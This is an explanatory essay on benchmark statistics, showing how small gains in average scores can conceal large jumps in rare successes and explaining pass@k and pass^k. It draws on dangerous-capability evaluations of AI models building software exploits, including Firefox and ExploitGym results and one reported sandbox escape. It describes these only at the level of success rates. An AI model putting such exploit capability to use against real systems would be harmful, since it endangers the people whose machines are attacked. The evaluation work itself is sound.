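# Why small benchmark gains can hide large jumps in rare AI successes

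## How many attempts become one score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding which answers are correct. Developers run a model on the tasks and publish the result, usually as a single percentage, which customers, journalists and regulators use to compare models. This works well enough for many purposes. For example, a company choosing a model to sort its invoices wants to know how often the model sorts them correctly, and the percentage it gets right over a few hundred invoices is a fair guide.

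Safety questions are often about rare successes. A government may want to know whether a model can break into a well-defended computer even occasionally, since an attacker can discard the failures and use the one success. A model that used to manage this once in a thousand tries and now manages it once in twenty is far more dangerous, yet its score on a broad benchmark may have changed by only a point or two, or too little to notice. When is the average the wrong number to watch, and what should replace it?

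### Why the same model gives different results

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. The temperature setting controls how much randomness there is, and at temperature 0 the software is supposed to pick the most probable token every time. A model working as an agent also issues commands and continues based on their output, so a small early difference in wording can lead to a different command, different output and eventually a different plan.

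In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which a model must repair code and automated tests check the repair. Each model attempted every problem ten times at each combination of two temperatures and two sets of supporting software, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Pairs of attempts at the same problem typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For one model, the median point of divergence was the fifth token.

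In one pair of attempts, the model had to make a small addition to the code that splits long lists into pages in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both attempts began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the "search" attempt, the model looked in a single file, inserted the new lines in the wrong place and broke the program. In the "check" attempt, it looked through the whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests.

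The temperature was 0 both times. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining randomness to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can depend on how the hardware divides the work and which requests it processes together. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the first difference between runs (from the fifth token to the 56th, for the model just mentioned), but the scores varied at least as much as before.

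The question "can this model do this task?" often has no yes-or-no answer, so evaluators need a few terms to ask it more precisely. An attempt, or run, is one independent try by a model at one task. It ends when the model succeeds, fails or exhausts its budget. The budget is the limit evaluators set on an attempt or group of attempts, measured in tokens, turns, time, money or number of tries. The checker is the program, person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

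*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats each attempt as the toss of a weighted coin. For a given agent and checker, each task has a fixed probability of success, called the per-attempt success rate, p. Nobody knows p exactly, but we can estimate it from repeated attempts. Three successes in ten attempts, for example, give an estimate of 30%. A different model, better tools, a larger budget or a laxer checker can each change p, so it doesn't measure the difficulty of the task alone.

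Values of p well away from 0 and 1 are common. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of how models handle simulated aircraft emergencies, 12 models each made three attempts at 73 tasks. In 268 of the 876 model-task pairs (30.6%), the three attempts included both successes and failures. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) uses real business software and gives partial credit. One model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. A different model scored 0.10 on that task all three times. It may be unable to do the task, but three attempts are weak evidence, because a model with a p of 5% would fail three times in a row about 86% of the time.

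### From a grid of attempts to one average

The raw result of an evaluation is a grid, with a row for each task and a column for each run through the benchmark. Here is an invented example with four tasks and five runs, where 1 marks a success.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
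| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Score for the run | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 45% |

Averaging along a row gives the estimate of p for that task. Averaging those estimates gives the aggregate score, the one number that stands for the whole benchmark:

aggregate score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N, for N tasks.

Averaging the five column scores gives the same 45%. In practice, many developers run the benchmark only once, which fills in a single column. For this imaginary model, a single run could have produced a published score anywhere from 25% to 75%.

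Real benchmarks have more tasks, so their total scores vary less between runs, but they still vary. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model and its supporting software. They calculate that detecting a true improvement of 2 points with reasonable confidence takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes about 36. Scores can vary more with weaker models. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a comparison of agents that trace the causes of software failures, one agent with a weaker model scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes over the same cases. With a stronger model, no agent's scores differed by more than 4.5 points between passes.

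A total can also stay nearly the same while many individual results change. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports two runs of the same baseline agent on the same 100 tasks, with scores of 88% and 91%. In the second run, the agent failed six tasks it had solved in the first and solved nine it had failed, so 15 outcomes changed while the score rose by three points.

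More runs would average out this noise, but they would not recover the spread of p across tasks, which averaging removes. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent spends 75% of its attempts on a task where it succeeds 20% of the time, and the other 25% on a task where it succeeds 80% of the time. Its average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, the same score as an agent that succeeds 35% of the time on both tasks. Extra attempts also can't fix a poor choice of tasks. If a benchmark contains few problems of the kind that matter for safety, running it a hundred times gives a very precise score that mostly reflects other problems.

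### Terms from cybersecurity

Much of the evidence on rare and dangerous successes comes from computer security, where attacks happen entirely inside a computer and it is often quick to check whether they worked. Six terms come up repeatedly.

- A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use.
- A crash is the sudden failure of a program, and an input that causes one can show that a flaw exists without giving the attacker any control.
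- An exploit is a working attack built from a vulnerability; the most serious ones achieve arbitrary code execution, meaning that the attacker can run any program on the target machine.
- A sandbox is a closed environment that keeps whatever runs inside it away from the rest of the computer or network.
- A capture-the-flag task is an exercise in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag.
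- A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which the model must carry out an attack of many steps.

A score of 60% can mean very different things on two cyber benchmarks because they count different events as success. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviews about fifteen such benchmarks. CyberGym has 1,507 old vulnerabilities, and the model succeeds if it crashes the flawed version of a program without crashing the repaired one. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities, and the model must achieve arbitrary code execution and prove it by reading out a secret string. A language model then judges whether the attack used the intended flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60 to 70% of its vulnerabilities permit such an attack in the default setting, so a score of 65% would be close to perfect.

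Scoring by averages can also exclude the most striking result. Claude Mythos Preview completed all of Cooling Tower, a cyber range from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in three of ten attempts. No other model completed it. Epoch AI scores ranges by the average number of steps a model completes, so it could not include this result in its index of cyber ability because the institute had not published that average.

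### Danger thresholds and the models that test them

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or withholds a model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains what makes an ability dangerous using a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is everything that actor already has, such as money, skill and equipment. A model is dangerous to the extent that it supplies missing rungs. The same model may therefore matter little to a novice who lacks ten rungs but a great deal to a criminal group that lacks one.

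Large developers write thresholds into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical", which *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) describes as the potential to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This description does not refer to an average success rate. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below the threshold because, in tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete one by itself "under the conditions tested". That qualifier matters because a finding of no successes depends on the number of attempts and the testing budget. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that expert testers working without the usual safeguards found that Sol's successor could use previously unknown vulnerabilities to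 run code of its choosing in hardened browsers.

Six models, all from 2026 and from the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, supply most of the comparisons in later sections:

- Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February). Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* ranks it second among the 155 models on its list at the time of release.
- Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) bears the date April 7, the day on which partner organizations received the model. Some published scores belong to an earlier and weaker internal version.
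- GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) appeared on April 23.
- GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, July, by 9to5Mac's dating, after a preview).
- GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September). It was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical for cybersecurity.
- GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November). Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*, reports that it meets the Critical threshold too.

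### Points, ratios and orders of magnitude

If a success rate rises from 50% to 55%, it gains 5 percentage points, and successes become 1.1 times as frequent. If another rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, it gains 4.9 points, almost the same, but successes become 50 times as frequent. When ratios get large, it is convenient to count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, by taking the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The 50-fold rise is about 1.7 orders of magnitude, and the 1.1-fold rise is about 0.04.

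The right way of counting depends on whether every success matters or only the first. Over a thousand attempts, the rise from 50% to 55% yields 50 extra successes and the rise from 0.1% to 5% yields 49. Anyone who values each success equally, like the company with the invoices, should count in points and treat the two improvements as nearly equal. An attacker who needs a single success would hardly notice the first improvement, which reduces the attempts he needs on average from two to slightly fewer. The second reduces them from a thousand to twenty.

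The same divergence appears in actual scores. The lower rows of this table compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, using the success rates OpenAI published when it launched Astra.

| Change | Points | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 50% to 55% | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| Example: 0.1% to 5% | 4.9 | 50 | 1.7 |
| SEC-Bench Pro: 79.1% to 85.4% | 6.3 | 1.08 | 0.03 |
| ExploitGym: 30.3% to 42.4% | 12.1 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
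| SRE-Bench: 55.9% to 88.0% | 32.1 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026: 5.5% to 39.0% | 33.5 | 7.1 | 0.85 |

Scores on SRE-Bench, which tests working out what a program does without seeing its source code, and the recent edition of ExploitBench, which requires exploits of newly found vulnerabilities, rose by almost the same number of points but by very different ratios. The choice of tasks matters as much as how the gain is calculated. On the original ExploitBench, which uses older vulnerabilities, the same two models scored 78.5% and 100%, a ratio of only 1.3. GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% was already too high for any successor to show a sevenfold gain.

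When success rates are high, it helps to compare failure rates instead. On SRE-Bench the failure rate fell from 44.1% to 12.0%, and this 3.7-fold drop describes the change better than "1.6 times as many successes". Ratios are unreliable when successes are rare. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and then twice in the next thousand, its observed success rate has doubled, but luck could easily explain the difference.

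## Why an average can barely move while rare successes multiply

Each task raises the average score in proportion to its gain in percentage points. If a benchmark has N tasks and the per-attempt success rate on one of them rises from 0.2% to 5%, success on that task becomes 25 times as frequent, but the average rises by only 4.8/N points. A task that goes from never solved to always solved adds 100/N points.

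### A worked example

A benchmark might have 100 tasks, of which 60 are easy for current models, 30 are middling and 10 are hard. A developer might then release a new model that does better on every task.

| Group | Tasks | Old p | New p | Points added to the score | Attempts per success, old | Attempts per success, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 95% | 97% | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
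| Middling | 30 | 50% | 55% | 1.50 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Hard | 10 | 0.2% | 5% | 0.48 | 500 | 20 |
| Whole benchmark | 100 | 72.0% | 75.2% | 3.18 | | |

The last two columns follow from p. If attempts are independent, the first success comes on attempt n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p, and it takes 1/p attempts on average.

The score rises by about three points, which looks like a routine update, but the average number of attempts needed for one success on a hard task falls from 500 to 20. If the hard tasks had not improved at all, the new score would have been 74.7% instead of 75.2%. Ordinary testing could not detect this half-point difference. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a one-point difference takes about 36 runs, and detecting half that difference takes roughly four times as many.

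A larger relative jump in p adds little more to the score. As long as p stays at or below 5% on the ten hard tasks, they can add at most half a point. A 25-fold rise from 0.2% to 5% would add 0.48 points, and a 25,000-fold rise from 0.0002% to 5% would add 0.50.

Dividing the new score by the old one also hides the jump. The result, 1.04, is an average of the three groups' ratios (1.02, 1.1 and 25), weighted by each group's share of the old model's successes. The hard tasks supplied only about one in 3,600 of those successes, so their 25-fold rise gets almost no weight.

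This invented example assumes that the hard tasks improved much more than the others. Two cybersecurity benchmarks give some evidence on whether that happens in practice.

### Reproducing a flaw and exploiting it

On CyberGym, where a model only has to reproduce a known flaw, Anthropic gave its models one try at each task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Claude Mythos Preview 83%. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic later revised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, which would cut the gain from 16 points to 9.

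*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the next stage of an attack, building the exploit. The researchers gave each model the program's source code, the scripts that build it, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Of the 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Each model had one attempt of up to two hours per flaw, and the researchers switched off the usual defenses.

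| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Points gained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 67% | 83% | 16 | 1.2 |
| ExploitGym, using the assigned flaw | 15 (1.7%) | 157 (17.5%) | 15.8 | 10.5 |
| ExploitGym, using any flaw | 36 (4.0%) | 226 (25.2%) | 21.2 | 6.3 |

The first two rows show almost the same gain in percentage points. But the newer model succeeds about a quarter more often on CyberGym and ten times as often on ExploitGym. If someone merged the two benchmarks into one with 2,405 tasks, the combined score would rise from about 43% to 59%, a 1.4-fold increase. A reader who saw only that score would have no reason to suspect a tenfold rise in working exploits.

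The third row uses a looser definition of success. Wang and colleagues normally count an exploit only if it uses the assigned flaw, which keeps the comparison between models controlled. But models often succeeded through a different flaw, usually a more useful one they found near the assigned one. Occasionally they gave up on the assigned flaw and searched the program for a new one. An attacker could use any of these exploits, so 6.3 is probably the better ratio for judging danger, while 10.5 is better for judging skill at a fixed problem.

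Flaws in ExploitGym that can't be exploited shrink the percentage-point gap between the two success rates but don't change their ratio. If only 65% of the flaws are exploitable, the success rates on those flaws are about 2.6% and 27%, and the second is still 10.5 times the first.

The gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview seems to reflect skill more than early stopping by Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, a slightly newer model, solved only seven tasks and, according to its logs, often stopped after concluding that a flaw was unexploitable. But Opus 4.6 made about as many model calls per task as Mythos Preview (286 and 289 on average). Extra time did not help it either. With a six-hour limit, it reached about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes and then stayed there, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

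The instructions may also have differed. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions, while Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026) say that all models had identical prompts. Anthropic ran the trials of both its models, and only a Claude-based judge decided whether their exploits used the assigned flaw. When the researchers checked this judge against human experts on 58 exploits, it made two mistakes, both in the model's favor, an error rate far too low to explain a tenfold difference.

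The gain extended beyond the easiest targets. Successes rose from 12 to 107 on ordinary programs, from 2 to 38 on V8 and from 1 to 12 on the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues also repeated the successful tasks with standard defenses switched on, such as placing a program's memory at random addresses. None of the 15 exploits from the older model, Opus 4.6, still worked, while 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 did. An increase from 0 to 45 has no meaningful ratio, but this comparison is the closest to a real attack.

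### The Firefox test

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. The researchers then asked the same model to exploit these flaws. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target machine. They ran this test several hundred times with different starting points, at a total cost of about $4,000, and the model succeeded twice.

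A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits on the same problem. In 29 further attempts, it gained control of a processor register, a step short of running its own code. They found a similar pattern when they graded crashes in other software by severity.

As usually quoted, "two against 181" compares an informal experiment with a formal one. Ben Asher and colleagues gave no exact number of attempts, so the old success rate could have been anything up to about 1%. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the formal version, which runs five trials for each of 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, or 250 in total. The model starts from the assigned category but may switch to another. It gets full marks for running code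 that copies a secret to another directory, and half marks for partial control.

The system card also charts Opus 4.6's results on this version. *Firefox 147*, a web page that transcribes the chart, lists full exploits in 0.8% of trials for Opus 4.6 and 72.4% for Mythos Preview. These percentages correspond to 2 and 181 successes out of 250, so the controlled comparison matches the informal one. The ratio is about 90, but it would have been about 60 if Opus 4.6 had succeeded once more.

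Anthropic found that almost all of the 181 successful runs relied on the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different category of crash. In effect, the 250 trials were mostly repeated attempts at one problem, breaking Firefox's JavaScript engine by the easiest available route. This makes the result better evidence about p, the per-attempt success rate, and weaker evidence about the range of problems the model can solve. On that one problem, p rose from under 1% to over 70%.

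Anthropic then removed the two bugs and ran the test again. According to *Firefox 147*, Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell to 4.4%, and Opus 4.6 had none. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one.

Someone attacking a browser that still contains the two bugs needs only one of them, so 72.4% is the relevant rate. Once Mozilla has fixed both, 4.4% is a better guide to the attacker's chances. That is still about one success in 23 attempts, while the older model had none.

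Removing the two bugs made full exploits 16 times rarer. But the share of trials in which Mythos Preview made at least some progress barely changed, from 84.0% with the bugs to 85.2% without them.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, made some progress in 12.0% of trials, up from 4.4%. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet could recognize the two best bugs but could not turn them into anything useful, and that it did better when it had to work on other bugs.

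These results don't show that either model could reliably break into a real Firefox browser. The test used a copy of the JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox or its other layers of defense, so an attacker targeting the real browser would have needed at least one more exploit to escape the sandbox. Carlini and colleagues describe one case in which Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities in a web browser and escaped its sandboxes, but they don't say how many attempts it took.

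### Does the choice of metric create the jump?

Some researchers would be suspicious of any result like this. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported cases of language models suddenly acquiring new abilities at a certain size come from how researchers score the answers, and that the models themselves improve smoothly.

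Their argument starts from a model's ability to predict single tokens. Suppose that the average prediction error falls smoothly as a model gets larger, following the formula (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The probability of getting one token right is then

q = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which also rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and the grader requires all of them to be right, the probability of a correct answer is roughly q^L. For a five-digit sum, raising q from 50% to 70% to 90% takes the success rate from 3% to 17% to 59%. (The same multiplication applies to long tasks that require every step to succeed.) If the grader instead counts the wrong digits, the expected number is about L × (1 − q), which falls from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The model has improved by the same amount in both cases, but only the first way of scoring makes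 it look sudden.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Larger models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when only perfect answers counted. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smaller models got some answers completely right, but at rates too low for the original tests to detect.

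They then examined claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% depended on one of two all-or-nothing metrics. One checks whether the answer matches exactly, and the other checks whether the model gave the highest probability to the right option. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump, it disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probability assigned to the right answer. They also made image-recognition systems appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough pass mark.

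Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that the mirage of emergent abilities exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful, stating explicitly that language models might have real emergent abilities and that its point applies to some of the earlier claims.

Later work supports this caution. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two sets of multiple-choice questions during training. Performance rose sharply once prediction error fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics such as the Brier score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that better metrics smooth out some jumps but leave others. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the mirage paper had fully dispelled the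 idea of emergence.

This dispute matters less than it seems for rare and dangerous successes. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a sudden rise in successes need not come from a sudden change inside the model, but not that the successes are unreal. Thieves who learn a safe's combination one digit at a time make steady progress, but they can open the safe only when they have every digit. Harm is often all-or-nothing in this way, and in those cases an all-or-nothing metric measures the right thing.

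The Firefox test lets us compare the two kinds of metric on the same trials. The table combines figures from *Firefox 147* and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026. It orders the models by how often they made at least some progress.

| Model | At least some progress | Full exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% |
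| Claude Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of trials with some progress rose by a factor of 1.3, while full exploits became six times as common. Opus 5 made some progress slightly more often than Mythos Preview but produced full exploits much less often. By September the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, produced full exploits in 245 of 250 trials, according to Anthropic.

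On ExploitBench, the average and the number of rare successes diverge even more. The benchmark breaks the exploitation of 41 flaws in V8 into 16 abilities, with arbitrary code execution at the top. When the testing software prompted models to keep going, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 abilities per attempt and Opus 5 averaged 10.14, not quite twice as many. Over 410 attempts, some with this prompting and some without, Opus 4.8 produced two complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99.

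Schaeffer and colleagues' argument explains this pattern well. It also suggests that partial-credit metrics are useful for forecasting. A safety team that saw Opus 4.8 make some progress in 69% of Firefox trials could have guessed that full exploits would soon become common, even though only 9% of trials had produced one. A test that recorded only full exploits would have given less warning.

Harm doesn't always require the model to succeed completely. Wang and colleagues note that a skilled attacker could complete a model's unfinished exploit himself. A count of full exploits therefore understates how useful the model is to him. A novice who can't fix anything himself needs a complete exploit. The right pass mark therefore depends on who is using the model, and a single test may need more than one.

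### When the average is a fair guide

An average misleads about rare successes only under certain conditions, and it is possible to say roughly what they are. Designers of school and aptitude tests often assume that the odds of solving a problem, p/(1 − p), depend on the gap between the person's ability and the problem's difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Under this assumption, an increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every problem. In the worked example, going from 0.2% to 5% on the hard tasks multiplies the odds by about 26. If the odds on the other tasks grew by the same factor, the middling tasks would go from 50% to 96% and the easy ones from 95% to 99.8%. The aggregate score would rise from 72% to 89%, much more than in a routine update.

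So if a model improves evenly and the benchmark has many middling tasks, the average will rise a lot when rare successes jump. The average rises little if there are few middling tasks. With 90 tasks at a 99% success rate and ten at 0.2%, the same 26-fold improvement in the odds would add only about 1.3 points. The average also rises little if the model improves mainly at the hard tasks, as in the worked example.

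Both conditions probably contributed to the contrast between CyberGym and ExploitGym. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the odds of success rose by a factor of about 2.4 on CyberGym and 12 on ExploitGym. These factors are rough because they are calculated from averages over tasks that differ in difficulty. CyberGym scores were also approaching their limit. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the benchmark's descriptions were too vague to identify the intended flaw, and suspected that the highest achievable score was below 95%. But treating 95% as a perfect score raises the CyberGym factor only to 2.9. The remaining gap suggests that Mythos Preview had improved more at building exploits than at reproducing flaws.

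Epoch AI's broader review is consistent with this. Epoch AI found a clear advance in exploit development but could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at discovering vulnerabilities, because companies were also spending much more on searching for them.

The same review shows that an average can work well if it includes hard enough tasks. Epoch AI combined the benchmarks into a single index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). Much of this lead came from harder tests, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Before those tests were available, many people thought that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally capable, partly because some scores came from the weaker early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

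An average is also a fair guide if all its tasks are of the kind that matters and about equally hard, since it is then close to p for each task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends separating tasks by difficulty before drawing conclusions about jumps, because mixing easy and hard tasks can hide changes within each group.

Breaking down the overall score is worthwhile even on a benchmark where nearly every task is hard, such as ExploitGym. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 overall, by 157 exploits to 120, but GPT-5.5 won by 22 to 12 on the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues consider kernel exploits an especially important sign of advanced ability.

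## Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts

Sorting tasks by difficulty exposes a jump on the hard ones, but evaluators often don't know in advance which tasks those are. Giving the model several attempts at every task exposes the same jump without any sorting. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one task

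pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The pass@k of a benchmark is the mean of this over its tasks, and pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

In the worked example with 100 tasks, pass@1 rose only from 72.0% to 75.2%, despite the 25-fold improvement on the ten hard tasks. With 100 attempts per task, both models are almost certain to solve every easy and middling task, so the difference in their scores comes from the hard tasks. The old model has an 18% chance of solving a hard task within 100 attempts, and the new one has a 99% chance. Pass@100 therefore rises from 91.8% to 99.9%, and the expected number of unsolved tasks falls from about eight to 0.06.

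With real models, too, a single run can miss many tasks that the model is able to solve. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a test in which the model Qwen3.8-Max attempted each of about 3,000 tasks involving scientific software three times. It solved 838 tasks at least once, including 383 that it solved only once and 129 that it solved all three times. A single run would have solved 474 on average.

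Milletarì and Kundu warn that putting a benchmark's average success rate into the pass@k formula generally gives the wrong answer. In the worked example, the old model's average of 72% would give a pass@10 of 99.9997%. Calculating pass@10 for each task and then averaging gives 90.2%, because the hard tasks stay mostly unsolved.

### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

The simplest way to measure pass@10 is to run ten attempts per task and count the tasks with a success, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed running a larger number of attempts, n, and counting the successes, c. Their estimate for one task is

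1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success.

Suppose a model succeeds twice in 100 attempts and we want pass@10. If we pick ten of the attempts at random, the first success is outside our ten with probability 90/100, and the second is then outside with probability 89/99. The estimate is

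1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99) = 19.1%.

Putting the observed rate of 2% into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 18.3%. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. The formula curves, so underestimating p lowers the result by more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it.

The unbiased estimate is still imprecise. With one success in the 100 attempts, the pass@10 estimate would have been 10.0%, and with three it would have been 27.3%. With no successes, the estimate would have been zero for every k, even if p is above zero. The estimator also needs at least k attempts, so forecasting pass@1,000 from 100 attempts requires further assumptions about very small values of p.

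The n attempts must be separate tries by the model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on the reliability and security of generated code, criticizes evaluations that run a single program through several test cases and use the number of test cases as n. The result depends on how varied the tests are and has nothing to do with retrying.

### Equal averages, different reach

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in how many tasks they can ever solve. If one model succeeds 30% of the time on every task, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If another always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is still 30%. An attacker with ten tries per target should prefer the first model, while a company that needs the same job done correctly every day should prefer the second if the job is one it can do.

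Pass^k measures the company's concern, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For one task it equals p^k, and the unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer service agents, which handle the same kinds of request repeatedly. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded about 61% of the time on retail tasks, but it passed all eight attempts on only about 25% of them. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, it would have passed all eight attempts on only about 2%, so it must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and done poorly on others.

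Recent models show the same spread. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks in which a simulated employee supplies information, approves payments and changes instructions.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |

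The models' ranking by pass@8 is the reverse of their ranking by pass^8. Grok completed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none in all eight attempts, while Sol completed only 14 at least once but five in all eight. With so few tasks, the three-task gap between Grok and Gemini on pass@8 could easily be luck. The eight-task gap between Grok and Sol is less likely to be luck, yet Sol scores higher on pass@1.

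A tie in pass@1 can also hide a difference in reliability. On the auditing tasks of *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), the models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeeded 29% of the time. But GLM-5.2 passed all eight attempts on 16% of tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on almost none.

Pass@k is useful when failed attempts can be discarded. When every result counts, the better measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. In security, the two measures often describe the defender's and the attacker's chances of success. If a safeguard must refuse a harmful request every time, its pass^k is the probability that it refuses all k attempts, and the attacker's pass@k is one minus that probability.

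The average success rate can also improve while pass@k at large k stays the same. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on five kinds of office work. Pass@1 rose by 4 to 15 points, but pass@20 was almost identical. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

### Repeated sampling from 2021 to 2024

Researchers first used pass@k to evaluate programming, where automated tests can pick out a correct program from many wrong ones. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 short problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Three of their example problems had per-attempt success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. At 0.5%, the model would usually look incapable in a single run, but it has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

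They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one of their smaller models, 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because higher temperatures produce more varied attempts and only one has to work. An evaluator who tunes the temperature for single attempts and then keeps it for many may therefore underestimate pass@100.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, the share that one model solved at least once rose from 15.9% with a single attempt to 56% with 250. The best published single-attempt result, from a combination of two stronger models, was 43%. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B had a pass@1 of 0.02%, which on its own could reasonably be rounded to zero, but with 10,000 attempts its score was 7.1%, more than 300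 times higher.

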